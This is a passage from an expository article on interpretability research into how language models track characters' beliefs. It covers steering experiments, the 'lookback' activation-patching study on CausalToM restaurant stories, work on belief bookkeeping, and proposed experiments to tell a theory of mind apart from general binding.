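The effect specific to the mind-related units is small, though. On the scale of the paper's statistical model, switching them off lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, only 0.06 more than switching off the unresponsive units. For pragmatics, the drop was 0.30 and the difference was 0.07. So around three quarters of the damage seems to come from losing that many units of almost any kind. Tsvilodub and colleagues also predicted that pragmatics would suffer more than general language ability, but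 the data didn't support this.

The units' function is also uncertain. Switching them off had a similar effect on a test of entity tracking, which asks where objects are after a series of moves and involves no minds. This fits Melanie Mitchell's suggestion that models keep track of variables in a story. The result doesn't show that models do only this, because people also have to remember where the marble is to work out what Sally believes.

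### What steering shows about an unsteered model

The best steering results are also evidence about the model before steering. The steering is the same whether or not Noor saw the swap, so it can't indicate which version of the story the model was given. If the steered model answers both versions correctly, the difference between its answers must come from its own processing of the text.

Suppose we measure the model's lean towards the facts as log P(almond) − log P(oat), and the lean is 3 when Noor sees the swap and 1 when she doesn't. Both are positive, so the unsteered model answers "almond" each time and appears to ignore whether she saw the swap. If steering lowers both leans by 2, they become 1 and −1, and both answers are right. If it lowers both by 4, they become −1 and −3, and the model answers "oat" each time, as DeepSeek-7B started to do in many stories. If the two leans had started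 equal, lowering both by the same amount could not have made both answers right.

Real steering passes through later layers and won't change every lean by the same amount. It can enlarge an existing difference between the versions but can't create one. The rise in Both from 31% to 58% therefore means that in at least 27% of the stories, Mistral-7B was already processing the two versions differently, though its answers didn't show it. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the figure is at least 44%. This supports the view that answers can understate what a model has worked out.

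It is weaker evidence that the model has worked out a belief, because the difference could also come from the word "not" or from the critics' narrow rule. None of these steering experiments used Ullman's altered stories, which could show whether the model is following that rule or tracking beliefs.

To test whether the improvement from steering depends on the belief directions, researchers could leave the activations unchanged and subtract a constant from the final score of whichever answer matches the facts. If this raised Both as much as steering does, the model's only problem would be that it leans too far towards the facts, and any method of reducing that lean would work as well as a belief direction.

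Successful steering also doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when nobody intervenes. A large push can produce activations that no ordinary text would produce, and later layers may respond to them in ways they otherwise wouldn't. To test ordinary use, researchers could remove the protagonist's belief from Mistral-7B's activations, leave the facts readable, and retest the model on the 31% of stories in which it already answers both versions correctly. If those answers depend on what the probe reads, the model should start getting them wrong. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Bortoletto and colleagues ran this test. Activation patching avoids unnatural pushes by replacing activations with ones the model produced on a different story.

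## How a model works out what a character believes

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to trace how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers, answers questions about characters' beliefs. They conclude that the model labels the characters and objects in a story by their order of appearance, then finds the answer by matching labels. In their February 2026 revision, they report that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct use the same method.

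### The restaurant stories

Patching requires pairs of stories that differ in a few chosen details and still make sense. BigToM often can't supply them. In one of its stories, opening a gate releases flood water, and if the gate stays closed, the rest of the story makes no sense.

Prakash and colleagues therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of much simpler stories built from four templates, 103 names, 21 containers and 23 possible contents. In the running example, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers. Three of the templates also state who can observe whom, as in "Bob can observe Carla's actions."

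Under the prompt's rules, a character forms a belief only by doing something or observing it, and the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. Bob believes the bottle holds beer because he filled it. If he can't observe Carla, the right answer for what he believes the cup holds is "unknown".

Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right 95% of the time when the story didn't mention who could observe whom and 92% when it did. The two other models analysed also scored above 80% on both kinds of story, but none of the other 12 models tested did. Gemma-3-27B, for example, scored 53% and 39%.

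### Order labels and two lookbacks

A lookback works rather like a cloakroom. An attendant hangs a coat on a numbered hook and gives its owner a ticket with the same number, and later the ticket leads back to the coat. Prakash and colleagues call the number on the hook the *address*, the ticket the *pointer* and the coat the *payload*. In a transformer, attention heads do the matching. A head computes a vector **q** from the later position and a vector **k** from each earlier position, and gives each earlier position a weight proportional to

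exp(**q** · **k** / √*d*), where *d* is the length of the vectors.

If the pointer and an address match, **q** · **k** is large, and the head fetches the payload from that position.

When the question is "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the model proceeds as follows.

1. It labels Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, container and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second ones. Patching locates the labels for characters and containers at their own words in layers 20 to 34.
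2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". In layers 33 to 38, the activations there contain "second character, second container" as an address and "second drink" as a payload.
3. The words "Carla" and "cup" in the question receive the same labels. By layer 34, copies of these have reached the last token, the colon after "Answer", where they serve as a pointer.
4. In the *binding lookback*, the pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model fetches the label "second drink". This label stays at the colon from layer 34 to layer 52.
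5. In the *answer lookback*, between layers 52 and 56, the label "second drink" becomes a pointer itself. It matches the same label at "coffee", and the model fetches the word.

This roundabout method makes sense because the model reads from left to right. It processes the story before it reaches the question, so it is useful to store labels that any later question can match.

### An answer that matches neither story

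The clearest evidence comes from patching between the running example and a second story. In the second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both stories end with the question about Carla and the cup, and the right answer is "coffee" in the original and "tea" in the second. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on the original but replaced the activations at the final colon with those from the second story, one layer at a time.

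| If the patched activations contain… | the model should answer |
|---|---|
| nothing that affects the answer yet | coffee |
| the names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| the word that answers the second story | tea |
| a label meaning "the first drink" | beer |

Patching any layer from 34 to 52 made the model consistently answer "beer", which is the wrong answer to the original story. The patch can't have copied that word from the second story, which doesn't mention beer. The right drink in the second story is the first one, and beer is the first drink in the original, which suggests that the patch carried the drink's position. From layer 56 on, the same patch produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, so by then the model had fetched the word itself.

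This experiment shows that the activations specify a place in the story's order. It doesn't distinguish a label for the first drink from labels for the first character and container, because all of them lead to beer in the original story. The information also takes up few dimensions. In their first preprint, Prakash and colleagues got both effects by patching subspaces of 30 dimensions or fewer, out of several thousand.

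To score such experiments, they use *interchange intervention accuracy* (an interchange intervention is another name for activation patching). They write the proposed method as a short algorithm, give one of its variables the value it would have on the second story, and record what the algorithm outputs. Then they patch the activations that supposedly hold that variable and record the model's answer. The score is the share of the *N* story pairs on which the two agree:

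IIA = (1/*N*) × (number of pairs where the patched model's answer = the altered algorithm's output).

A high score supports the algorithm, but a different algorithm that predicts the same answers would score equally well. The most convincing tests are therefore those where the algorithm predicts an odd result. In one such test, a second story has the same people, containers and drinks as the first, but in the opposite order. The researchers replaced the activations at "beer" in the first story with those at "beer" in the second, and did the same for "coffee". Each replacement came from the same word at a different place in the order, yet the model's answer switched from "coffee" to "beer".

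Another test changed the order labels at the names and containers. If the pointer and the address are both copies of these labels, they should change together and still match. The model kept its original answer, as this predicts. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the answer switched to the other drink. Both results would be quite hard to explain without two copies that have to match.

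### Adding what one character sees

If Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should also believe that the cup holds coffee. For this case, Prakash and colleagues propose a third step, the *visibility lookback*. The model creates a label at the sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla, keeps one copy there as an address, and passes another to later words as a pointer. It then uses the pointer to fetch information about Carla.

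In one test, researchers started from a story in which Bob can't observe Carla, so the answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is "unknown". They patched in activations from a story in which Bob can observe her, and checked whether the model's answer changed to "coffee".

| Patched words | Layers where the patch works |
|---|---|
| the sentences about observing | 10 to 23 |
| the question and the word "Answer" | after 31 |
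| both | from 10 on |

Patching either part alone doesn't work between layers 24 and 31. The researchers attribute this to the resulting mismatch between the pointer and the address. This is weaker evidence than the "beer" result because gradual copying could also explain it. If information moved from one place to the other over several layers, patching either place partway through would change only some of it.

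The researchers are also unsure what the visibility lookback fetches. When they stopped the second sentence about observing from drawing on earlier sentences, the effect weakened, which suggests that the sentence gathers information about the observed character. They think that information is probably Carla's order label, but call this speculation. In stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models still answered well when observing wasn't mentioned, but none did so consistently when it was.

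### What the experiments leave out

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, enough to distinguish an effect that appears nearly every time from chance. The researchers kept only stories the model had answered correctly, so the lookbacks explain its successes but not why models fail Ullman's altered stories. The prompt and the stories also remove what makes Ullman's versions hard. The containers are explicitly opaque, the text specifies who can observe whom, and the instructions explain how seeing leads to believing.

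No character in CausalToM ever holds a false belief. Nobody changes a drink after it has been poured, so a character has either a true belief about it or none. A model that simply reports the facts fails the "unknown" questions, but unlike classic false-belief tasks, the stories never test whether a model can keep track of a character's outdated belief or replace it when the character sees a change.

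Prakash and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary check with Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, which does contain false beliefs. In one example, the right answer to a question about Noor's pitcher is "almond milk". They replaced the activations at the last token with those from an unrelated story whose right answer, "thrilling plot", is the first of the two states it mentions. Patches in layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story, and patches after layer 59 made it answer "thrilling plot". These layers are close to those in the restaurant stories. The results for sentences about who saw what were also similar. Patches to that sentence worked up to layer 17, and patches to the question worked after layer 26.

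This makes it more likely that the model uses pointers for false beliefs as well. But in BigToM, the first state mentioned is usually the one from before the change, so a signal meaning "give the outdated answer" would produce "oat milk" just as an order label would. The pointers also occupied substantially different subspaces in the two sets of stories, even though they seemed to serve the same function. The researchers couldn't repeat all their experiments on BigToM, so the evidence for the binding lookback comes almost entirely from stories without false beliefs.

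### The case for a systematic solution

In these experiments, the model's answers depended on the story's structure rather than on superficial associations, such as cups usually holding coffee. The same label led to "beer" in one story and "tea" in another, and the method worked with varied combinations of names, containers and drinks. The model also used pointers and addresses, which it would not need if it were recalling memorised answers. Prakash and colleagues have therefore ruled out one way that a model could give the same answers as people without using the same kind of computation.

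The model's answer also depends on which character the question is about. When the researchers changed only that character's order label, the answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink, so the model isn't just looking up what is in the cup. Storing a value for each character-object pair is also most of what Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind requires.

A systematic method can still be narrow. Lookbacks could implement the rule that fits GPT-4's answers to altered stories. The model would find the right drink whenever the text stated who saw what, and go wrong whenever it had to infer this from a box being made of glass. The evidence therefore counts much more against memorised answers than against the critics' better hypothesis, that the model follows a narrow rule.

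### The case for general bookkeeping

The other interpretation is that the model tracks which things go together, and beliefs are one of many examples. In the "beer" experiment, Carla filled the cup herself, so "What does the cup contain?" would have the same answer as the question about her belief.

Models use similar lookups in tasks that don't involve beliefs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. (Geiger also worked on the lookback study.) They designed pairs of texts so that a patched model would give different answers depending on whether it looked up an item by its order, by the name paired with it, or by a direct pointer to it. With lists of 20 groups of items, order controlled the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, order accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's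 answers, and the model relied more on the other two methods.

A formula combining all three methods predicted that model's answer probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using order alone gave about 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item as equally likely. Prakash and colleagues' stories had only two or three characters, so their account may be incomplete for longer stories. Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that model activations in general consist of bindings between roles and the things that fill them, such as "subject" and "chef". If they are right, we should find bindings when a model processes belief stories, whether or not it has a theory of mind.

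Whatever keeps a belief apart from the facts is the part of the process most likely to be specific to minds. Steele and colleagues looked for it with texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They had already found that the colour itself carries no usable mark of whose view it is, but at the last word of the question they found a small subspace that selects which colour the model gives as its answer. Patching this subspace from a text about a different object and colour made the model switch from the real colour to the believed one, always the believed colour in the text it was reading. When they removed the subspace from OLMo-2-7B during an otherwise ordinary run, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero and the answers shifted towards the real colour. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The result shows that the model normally relies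 on something that separates Anna's view from reality, and the test is close to the removal experiment required by Harding's criterion of use.

That selector also seems to work for contexts other than beliefs. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) compared beliefs with other contexts in which an object can have a different colour, including paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. They trained a subspace to control the answer in one context, then applied it unchanged to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is full control, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Control transferred between beliefs and hypothetical situations at least as well as between other pairs of dissimilar contexts.

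This is the most direct evidence for the bookkeeping reading, but it comes from beliefs that the text states outright and from models with about 3 billion parameters. In Steele and colleagues' other study, models of that size were too small to reliably infer beliefs from what a character sees, which is the part of the task most likely to need a theory of mind. The researchers also never used a story in which one person has two names, like the one about Mitch, so they didn't test a feature that beliefs have and paintings lack.

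*Mechanist* (2026) reports some evidence in the other direction. It identifies attention heads in Pythia models that are involved in answering questions about stated beliefs, and finds similar heads in OLMo. As Pythia-1B got better at these questions during training, masking the heads had a larger effect. But heads can be necessary for belief questions without being specific to them. To show that these heads are specific, a study would need to find that masking them doesn't impair answers to equally difficult questions about paintings or yesterday.

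### Looking up an answer and recording who saw what

Another way to compare the readings is to look at where models fail. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is, using stories written so that each added name changes which event determines the answer. Across four recent models that answered directly, accuracy fell from 73.5% with one name to 20% with four. People also did badly, though they couldn't reread the stories.

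When Gemma 4 31B got a four-name question wrong, 75% of its answers were right for a shorter chain, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. For Qwen3-32B the figure was 50%. To find out where these answers came from, the researchers blocked the models from drawing on one paragraph at a time. When an answer was right, blocking the paragraph with the event that settled it made the answer more than 100,000 times less probable. When a model gave the answer to a shorter chain, it was usually still retrieving information from the story, but from the wrong event. The paragraph that settled the shorter chain mattered most in 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen.

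You and colleagues then split the task between a model and an ordinary program. The model read the story and recorded who had access to each event and who was aware of that access, and the program used these records to answer the questions. On five-name questions, average accuracy across the four models was 81%, compared with 42.5% for the best prompting method. When the researchers supplied correct records, the program answered all 90 questions in one set correctly.

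The program only searches a list, so even a deeply nested question about beliefs can be answered by lookup once the records are right. But writing the records requires working out who noticed what, who was misled, and who was seen watching. If models have any mechanism specific to reasoning about minds, they more likely use it to write the records than to search them. In Prakash and colleagues' account, the writing step is the visibility lookback, which is also the step they understand least.

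### Experiments that could separate the readings

One useful experiment would replace the people with things that have no minds. Bob and Carla could become two stock lists, each recording what its own machine pours, and "Bob can observe Carla's actions" could become "List A copies the entries from List B." Because the two stories would have the same structure, researchers could patch the visibility label from one into the other. If "can observe" and "copies the entries from" were interchangeable inside the model, that would strongly support the bookkeeping reading.

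A failed patch would be less informative, because the pointers occupied different subspaces in CausalToM and BigToM even though both are about beliefs. The label would be evidence of something specific to minds only if it transferred between differently worded stories about people but not from those stories to lists.

Another useful test would be to change "opaque" to "transparent" and drop the sentences about observing, so that the model has to infer that Bob would see the coffee in Carla's cup if he looked. If the model still answered "unknown", researchers could patch in the visibility label from a story that says Bob can observe Carla. If the answer then became "coffee", the lookups would be intact and the model would have failed to infer from the cup's transparency that Bob can see the coffee. This experiment is feasible now because Llama-3-70B-Instruct is open, and it would extend the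 lookback account to the altered stories that started the dispute.

Finally, the same pointer should affect what the model predicts Bob will do. If a customer orders coffee and a patch changes what Bob believes is in the cup, a model with a theory of mind should also change its prediction about whether he serves it. But the prediction may not change. In a task that didn't involve characters' beliefs, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigned objects to people by colour. Patching one subspace always changed the colour the model reported but never changed the person it chose.
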